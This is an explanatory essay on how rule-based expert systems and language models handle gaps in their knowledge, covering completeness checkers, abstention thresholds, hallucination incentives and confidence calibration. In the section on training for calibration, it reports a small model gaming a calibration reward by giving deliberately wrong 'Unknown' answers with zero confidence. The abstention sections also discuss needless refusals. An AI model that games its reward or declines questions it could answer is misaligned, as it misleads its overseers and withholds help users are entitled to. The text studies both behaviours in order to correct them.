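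If the rules for identifying an organism usually mentioned its stain and shape, and an expert wrote a new rule that mentioned only the stain, TEIRESIAS could suggest adding a condition about shape. This helped catch careless omissions, but the suggestions came from patterns in the existing rules, so TEIRESIAS could not propose a condition that no rule had used. It also needed a nearly complete set of rules to learn from, and comparing a new rule with a model of existing ones could not show whether a patient was a suitable case for MYCIN.

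### A table of missing rules

In 1982, Suwa and colleagues described a more systematic checker they had written for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. The checker takes all the rules that set the same value in the same context, collects every condition those rules use, and lists all the combinations of those conditions. It then looks for combinations that no rule covers.

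*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe) shows the result for the dose of one drug, Cytoxan, in a particular drug combination. The rules use three conditions, which give eight cases.

| Case | Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Checker's finding |
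|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | 80, with 76 as a default | No problem |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Duplicate rules |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 76, a default | No problem |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | 82, with 76 as a default | No problem |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflicting doses |
| 7 | No | No | No | 76, a default | No problem |
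| 8 | Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

In cases 4 and 8, the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, but no rule gives one. The checker drafts the missing rule in English and leaves the dose blank for an expert to fill in. It needs no patient data and can run before the rest of the program works. While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes a similar program, CHECK, which was applied to a wide variety of knowledge bases.

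Some gaps are harmless because the missing combination of conditions can't occur. Suwa and colleagues mention pregnant men and alcoholic infants, and they leave it to an expert to decide which gaps are real. Progress' *Handle limitations of the completeness checker* warns that the company's current tool also can't tell whether a missing combination makes sense. In its example, the tool completes a set of rules for high-risk pregnancies by adding a case for patients who are not female.

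A default rule can hide a gap. Rule 76 has only one condition, that the blood counts don't require a lower dose, and it is the only rule covering cases 3 and 7. If someone deleted that condition, rule 76 would apply to all eight cases and the checker would report nothing missing, even though nobody had given cases 4 and 8 any more thought.

The most serious limit is that the table's columns come only from conditions the rules already use. If no rule mentions kidney disease, a patient with failing kidneys still falls into one of the eight rows. Adding the two missing rules would complete the table, but the dose could still be unsafe for that patient. The checker did once lead the team to a fault in the vocabulary. It proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, and while discussing it the team realized that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single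 condition. But that fault was in terms the rules already contained, and it took people to recognize it.

The number of rows also doubles with each additional yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024 rows. And the method relied on ONCOCIN treating every value as certain. In a system like MYCIN, a patient's findings could partly match several rows at once.

### Writing the scope down

Each ONCOCIN rule also specified where it applied. One rule applies only to drugs in two named combinations. It sets the dose to 75% of the previous one in the first cycle after an interrupted cycle, provided the blood counts are good enough. For any other combination, the program doesn't try the rule. MYCIN's rules didn't specify where they applied. A statement that MYCIN covered only the blood and the membranes around the brain would have stopped it from treating cholera in the intestines. It would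 not have prevented the mistake about *Legionella* if the bacteria came from a blood sample, because that case would have seemed to fall within the stated coverage.

Lenat's CYC project, which began in 1984, tried to supply the everyday knowledge that specialist programs lacked. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that people cope with unexpected problems by falling back on more general knowledge, and wanted programs to do the same. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had by then entered about a million general statements by hand. Each belonged to one or more contexts with stated assumptions. For instance, the statement that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts assumes adequate light and fails during heart surgery. To use a statement in a new context, CYC has to bring along any assumptions that the new context doesn't share.

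A CYC prototype could spot errors in personnel records, such as an employee hired before being born. The same kind of check would catch a record of amniotic fluid taken from a man. But people still had to write CYC's vocabulary, though it was far larger than MYCIN's, and an assumption could trigger a warning only if somebody had stated it. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded in 1987 that they had less hard evidence for the value of broad knowledge than for that of specialist knowledge.

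### Leaving it to the doctor

MYCIN's builders left it to the doctor using the program to judge whether a case was within its scope. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the program assumed a "cooperative and knowledgeable user" and that its builders knew of no safeguards against malice or ignorance. The chapter describes McCarthy's amniotic fluid test as malicious, but it also reports that people without medical training, including one of its own authors, had run into similar faults through ignorance.

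McCarthy partly agreed with them. In the discussion printed with his lecture *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Of the experts he had asked about selling the program to doctors, some would have allowed it if someone kept the knowledge base up to date, while others thought MYCIN was nowhere near ready because it didn't know its own limitations.

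The reply works well for cholera, since a doctor would know that the patient needed fluids. It is much weaker for *Legionella*, where the doctor would have to realize that one bacterium was missing from a list of 120. MYCIN's explanations were meant to let doctors decide whether to follow its advice, but here the explanation would contain only three true findings and a reasonable rule. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* notes that doctors are most likely to want a program's advice when a problem is unusual, and often when the patient is acutely ill. In those cases the program's list is more likely to be incomplete, and the doctor is less likely to notice.

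Nobody found out how well doctors would have judged MYCIN's scope in practice. The team never tested the program on hospital wards, and its blinded comparison with doctors used only cases of meningitis, which MYCIN was built for. The builders relied mainly on redundancy to protect against error. Several rules and findings bore on each conclusion, so that a single mistake would matter less. Redundancy doesn't help when a concept is missing, because all the overlapping rules lack it. The builders admitted that they were always tempted to add more rules before rethinking the framework, and so would be "slow to discover corrections for fundamental limitations".

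## Deciding when a language model should decline to answer

MYCIN's builders relied on doctors to bring the program suitable cases. Chatbot developers can't rely on users in this way, because anyone can ask a chatbot about anything, and it can produce a fluent reply to every question. They therefore need a rule for when the model should decline. Once somebody has decided how bad a wrong answer is, developers can work out the rule with simple arithmetic.

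### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses *L* points, and declining earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) for answering. Answering is better than declining when this score is above 0, which happens when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). If *t* is this threshold, then *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*), so a designer who wants answers only when confidence is above *t* should deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each mistake.

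| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An equivalent scheme gives one point for a correct answer, zero for a mistake, and *t* points for declining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering again raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

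How confident a model should be before it answers depends on what the user will do with the answer. A traveller who gets the wrong gate may miss a flight, while one who hears "I don't know" only has to find a departure board, so the model should answer only if it is highly confident. In a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, the model should always guess.

The rule goes back to research on pattern recognition, which includes work on programs that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best way for such a program to use a "reject option". The program calculates the probability of each category and chooses none of them if the highest probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

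Chow also showed how to work out the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 makes a program reject another 100 cases. Its confidence in those cases was about 0.71, so about 29 would have been errors. Adding up the errors from such steps gives the error rate without checking any answers. Both results assume that the program's probabilities are correct.

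MYCIN's designers never stated how much harm a mistake would do, so they had no such basis for its cutoff of 0.2. If certainty factors had been probabilities, that cutoff would have implied that a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining, and a threshold also deals with only one of them. A case may be ambiguous, with evidence that fits several answers, or it may be unlike any of the examples the program learned from. Low confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity, but a program can assign very high confidence to its answer in an unfamiliar case, as MYCIN's rules would have done with *Legionella*.

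Hendrickx and colleagues also describe three places to put the decision to decline. A separate filter can examine a question before it reaches the program, a second component can check the program's confidence in its answer, or "reject" can be one of the program's own outputs. A language model that has learned to reply "I don't know" belongs to the last type. Training can improve its answering and declining together, but the two are then hard to separate, so a developer can't easily tell why the model declined.

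### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models do not penalize mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

If a test counts only right answers, a guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors.

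In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show the effect clearly by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if each mistake costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
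| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its replies were wrong. GPT-5-mini would score higher if each mistake lost just a tenth of a point. It also had higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%, when both models were told always to guess. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore came from declining to answer some questions, not from being less able to answer them.

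### Why errors arise before anyone grades the model

Grading can explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trace the false statements themselves to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Their main result is that a well-trained network will produce errors at this stage even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors chosen at random from E. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

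error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test:

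1. It may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives an accepted error a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore writes that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test.
2. It may reject valid statements from the training text. If δ is small, about the same share of the model's own writing must lie below the cutoff. Valid statements can fill only a little of that space, at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest consists of errors.

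Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is small. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never read. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. Turing's idea was that the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, which lowers this minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

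The theorem doesn't rule out a finished product that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is close to a classical knowledge system. The theorem allows it because it isn't built to imitate the range of ordinary text, but this also means it can't do tasks such as writing a letter.

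An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, oddly counted only what the source documents contained as fact. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinated whenever it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia. This amounts to a closed-world assumption about an encyclopedia, under which a true statement about an obscure village would count as a hallucination if it were missing from Wikipedia. In the 2025 theorem, V can include true statements that the training text lacks.

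### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test scores mistakes. A question might end with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version gives 3.) They want well-known benchmarks to adopt such instructions, since separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

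If test designers state the penalty for a wrong answer, they don't have to agree on how heavily to penalize mistakes in general. A single model can then do best at every threshold by guessing when the penalty is low enough and declining when it is too high. If the penalty is unstated, a model that declines often will do best under some scoring rules, and one that guesses often will do best under others.

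In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how this would affect a developer's choices. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question without and with this check.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
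| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who judged the check only by accuracy would reject it for all four models, while one who scored answers with the stated penalty would adopt it. Scores also rose slightly when the instructions set the penalty at zero. But in that condition Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the result doesn't show that a model can decline to answer without losing accuracy.

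The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty for a mistake reveals overconfidence, but it does not give a model an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely give a chatbot a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on these tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Their scoring also treats all mistakes alike, although a wrong weight limit for a lift is far more dangerous than a wrongly expanded acronym.

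Another objection is that the argument proves guessing is the best strategy for maximizing accuracy, but doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models results from accuracy scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally.

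*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports another explanation, from DeVilling, who blames training on human ratings for rewarding fluent assertions whether or not the model has good grounds for them. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research in which such training made models' language more overconfident. Both explanations could be right, but they call for different remedies. If human ratings are the main cause, better benchmarks won't help much unless developers also change what the ratings reward.

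### Familiar names and a default of declining

Researchers have begun to find the mechanisms inside models that lead them to answer or decline. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. Some features respond to whether the model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's name or a film title.

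Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features, which affected whether a chat model refused to answer. They had found the features in the base model, before its training as a chatbot, so later training seems to have reused an existing way of recognizing names. The features also interfere with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

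*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traced a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default ones. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

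This looks like a default rule with an exception, which a Prolog programmer could write as

```
decline(Name) :- not familiar(Name).
```

The default is more cautious than the closed-world assumption, because an unfamiliar name leads to "I don't know" instead of "no". But a familiar name can switch off the default even when the model lacks the fact that the user wants. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. A logic program can instead test for the fact itself, for instance by searching for a paper with Karpathy as its author and declining if the search fails.

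The analogy is also inexact in other ways. A Prolog condition either succeeds or fails, while a feature can be weakly or strongly active, and many features act at once. A programmer who finds a bad exception can correct that line and leave the others alone, but a neural network has no such line to correct. Training produced the mechanism, and researchers had to reconstruct it by experiment for particular models and questions.

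### What AbstentionBench found

Some questions have no definite answer for the model to recall, even when the subject is familiar. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for it.

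Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 such questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The questions fall into six groups.

| Type of question | Why a definite answer would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
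| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a personal view |
| Underspecified context | The background omits a necessary detail |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants |

These groups call for different replies, such as correcting the premise or asking what the user meant, but the benchmark counts all of them as abstention. Another language model classifies the replies, and it was correct on 88% of a sample that people had also labelled. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether models abstained on answerable questions, and found that they seldom did.

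The 20 models varied widely. Some had almost perfect recall on one set of questions with unknown answers, but recall fell to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3.1 models made almost no difference on average.

Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, which this training emphasizes. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

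The reasoning often mentioned that information was missing, but the model then invented the missing detail or gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it. So in at least some failures to abstain, the model has already detected that the question can't be answered.

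Results from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training, hint at the cause. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, when the model learned from example replies and from people's preferences between replies, though not on questions with missing context. It fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives and is more direct evidence than a list of benchmarks, because it compares the same model before and after the reward. But the last stage also changed what the model was trained on, so the reward may not be the only cause.

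A prompt describing when the model should not answer substantially improved abstention without causing many more needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty. All the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Scores on a test that penalizes mistakes

Models have since improved greatly on at least one test that penalizes mistakes. AA-Omniscience consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 0.5.

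When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. A little later, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a score of 13. It had answered 54% of the questions correctly but had given wrong answers to 88% of the others. Those wrong answers, about 40% of the whole test, cancelled most of the points it had earned for right ones.

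During 2026 the top score rose to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis, and then to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads this version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, but Gemini makes far fewer mistakes. The published scores imply roughly these results:

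| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

With no penalty for mistakes, Fable would win by about nine points. If the penalty were 3 points per mistake, Gemini would win easily, unless Fable declined more often when told of the higher penalty.

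Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, 4%, but isn't among the three models with the best overall scores.

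AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, so a model can do well by learning which facts it tends to get wrong. The rise in scores therefore doesn't show that models have become equally good at noticing a false premise or a missing weight.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also build the penalty into training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If right answers earn 1, abstentions 0 and mistakes −*L*, training pushes the model towards answering only when its probability of being right exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*).

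*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that most such methods fix a single attitude to risk. A model trained with a penalty of 1 will guess too readily for a doctor who wants 90% confidence. Wu and colleagues tried to solve this by putting the target in the prompt during training, but reported that the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to the target. The 2026 paper offers a new training method for the same purpose. Developers can instead train the model to state a confidence with each answer and let separate software apply the threshold, which they can then change without retraining.

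Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence can encourage it to give wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly states 0.6 loses 0.24 points on average. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this behaviour in a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In the example above, an extra point for each right answer removes this incentive, because the honest reply then earns 0.36 points on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 0.

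Even without such tricks, training can make a model decline questions it could have answered. Each needless refusal loses the expected score of the missing answer, p − (1 − p)L. With a 1-point penalty for a mistake (L = 1) and a 90% chance of being right (p = 0.9), declining loses 0.8 of a point.

*CalibraRL* (2026) looked for needless refusals in models that answer from retrieved documents. For questions that had led to "I don't know", it used repeated attempts to calculate how often the model was right when it did answer. Accuracy was low on many of these questions, so declining was sensible, but it was above 50% on some and close to 100% on others. *CalibraRL* therefore adjusts the reward for declining according to how well the model performs on each question. The measurement excludes questions on which every attempt was "I don't know", because they provide no answers to check. If the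 model could have answered some of those correctly, the true number of needless refusals is higher.

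## Reporting how sure a language model is and on what evidence

The threshold rule for declining to answer works only if the system has a reliable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In MYCIN, a doctor could trace a certainty factor of 0.48 back to the rules and findings behind it. A language model has no such rules, so developers have to estimate its confidence from what it writes or from activity inside its network.

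### Four ways to estimate confidence

Suppose a user asks which gate flight 102 leaves from, and the model replies "B4". The simplest estimate of the model's confidence is the probability it gave "B4", say 0.7, which it computes anyway as it writes. This makes most sense for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. In ordinary prose, "B4", "Gate B4" and "It leaves from B4" mean the same thing but divide the probability between them.

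Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. This works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports earlier research which found that models trained on human feedback could state confidences that were more reliable than their token probabilities, the probabilities of the pieces of text they write.

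A third method is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If six of ten replies give B4, three give A2 and one gives gate 7, the confidence in B4 is 0.6. Semantic entropy instead measures how the replies are spread across all the groups. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the replies, and is about 0.90 here. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed.

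A probe is a small program that learns to predict from a network's internal activity whether the network's answer will be right. To train one, developers need access to that activity and a set of questions with known answers. The probe may work less well on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, computed twelve such signals, including a probe, for eight open models that answered every problem eight times, and then tried seven ways of giving more confident answers more weight in a vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set reliably beat a simple majority vote. The weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the majority, and when it differed it was right only 56% of the time. For one model, answers with a high probability were correct more often than others when its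 reasoning mode was off, but less often when it was on.

These results concern choosing among a model's own answers. If all eight answers agree, no weighting can change the winner, but low confidence could still be a good reason to decline to answer.

### How well stated confidence matches results

Language models can be well calibrated before anyone trains them as chatbots. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among repeated answers from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step.

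Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining rewards good predictions. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering that figure would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that difficult because the answer depends on reasoning the model has yet to produce. They proved parts of this account and tested the rest by experiment.

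Stated confidence is a different measure, and it tends to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to give probabilities with their answers to six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but underconfident on easier science questions. Subtracting nine points from every stated figure would therefore correct the average but make the models even more underconfident on the easier questions.

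In one of the six sets, the model's stated confidence can be compared with true probabilities. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. Over the whole set, average confidence was much closer to average score for reasoning models (53.5% and 54.2%) than for ordinary chat models (66.5% and 52.8%).

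*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some with answers that are almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser.

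The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A model that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, while one that states 50% and is right half the time scores 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated. The ranking by Brier score therefore doesn't show which model judges its own knowledge best.

Calibration can fail badly on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then try to settle them. After unclear and already answered questions were removed, 87 remained.

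| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The stated chances implied about 54 successes, but the model had nine. Part of the gap may come from selection, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will include many it has overrated. The stated chances still ranked the conjectures usefully. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time.

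A developer can use a good ranking even when the confidence figures are wrong, by replacing each figure with the success rate of earlier answers given the same figure. Here, a stated 0.8 would become 0.375, although that estimate would be based on only eight conjectures. MYCIN's team never did this for certainty factors.

### Five sources worth 0.4 each

Under MYCIN's formula for combining agreeing evidence, five sources with certainty factors of 0.4 each give running totals of 0.4, 0.64, 0.78, 0.87 and 0.92. If the last four sources only repeat the first, the total should stay at 0.4, but a certainty factor doesn't record where the evidence came from.

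This formula is still in use. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) describes a program that reads medical abstracts and combines their confidence scores by noisy-OR, the same formula under another name. The formula treats each piece of evidence as independent, so five abstracts about a single trial could raise a score from 0.4 to 0.92. However, the program does keep contrary findings separate instead of letting them cancel.

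Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Statisticians describe the cases in between with an effective number of sources,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five sources count as five if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 1.7, and no number of further sources can raise the total above 2.

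### Repeated samples from one model

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured the correlation between a model's repeated judgments for seven open models. Each model judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. On a set where half the answers were correct, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

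A model has a tendency on each question, perhaps to say "correct" nine times out of ten. Further samples measure that tendency more precisely but can't show whether it is right. Treating the samples as independent evidence repeats the mistake in Heckerman's example of counting three news reports based on one telephone interview as separate sources.

Agreement among samples can still be good evidence, as the results for base models show, but it should count as a single piece of evidence. If nine of ten samples agree, a developer should check how often answers with that much agreement have been right in the past. Combining the nine as if they were separate sources would produce near certainty almost every time.

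Some errors produce no disagreement between samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples all give the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy is then zero, just as it is when all the samples give the same right answer. Althoubi reports that this measure ranks a right answer above a wrong one 88% of the time for errors that vary between samples, but only 46% of the time for self-consistent errors, which is slightly worse than chance. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the law school admission test, where the leading models' few mistakes recurred in all five samples.

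Reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five problem sets. With reasoning on, there were also far fewer problems that the models mostly got wrong, so voting remained about as useful overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, checking whether its answers agree is less likely to reveal the error.

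Asking different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

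Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

### Web pages that copy each other

A model that searches the web may find the same press release on five sites. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting statements about invented people, places and products. The models generally preferred statements from government agencies and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. Repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

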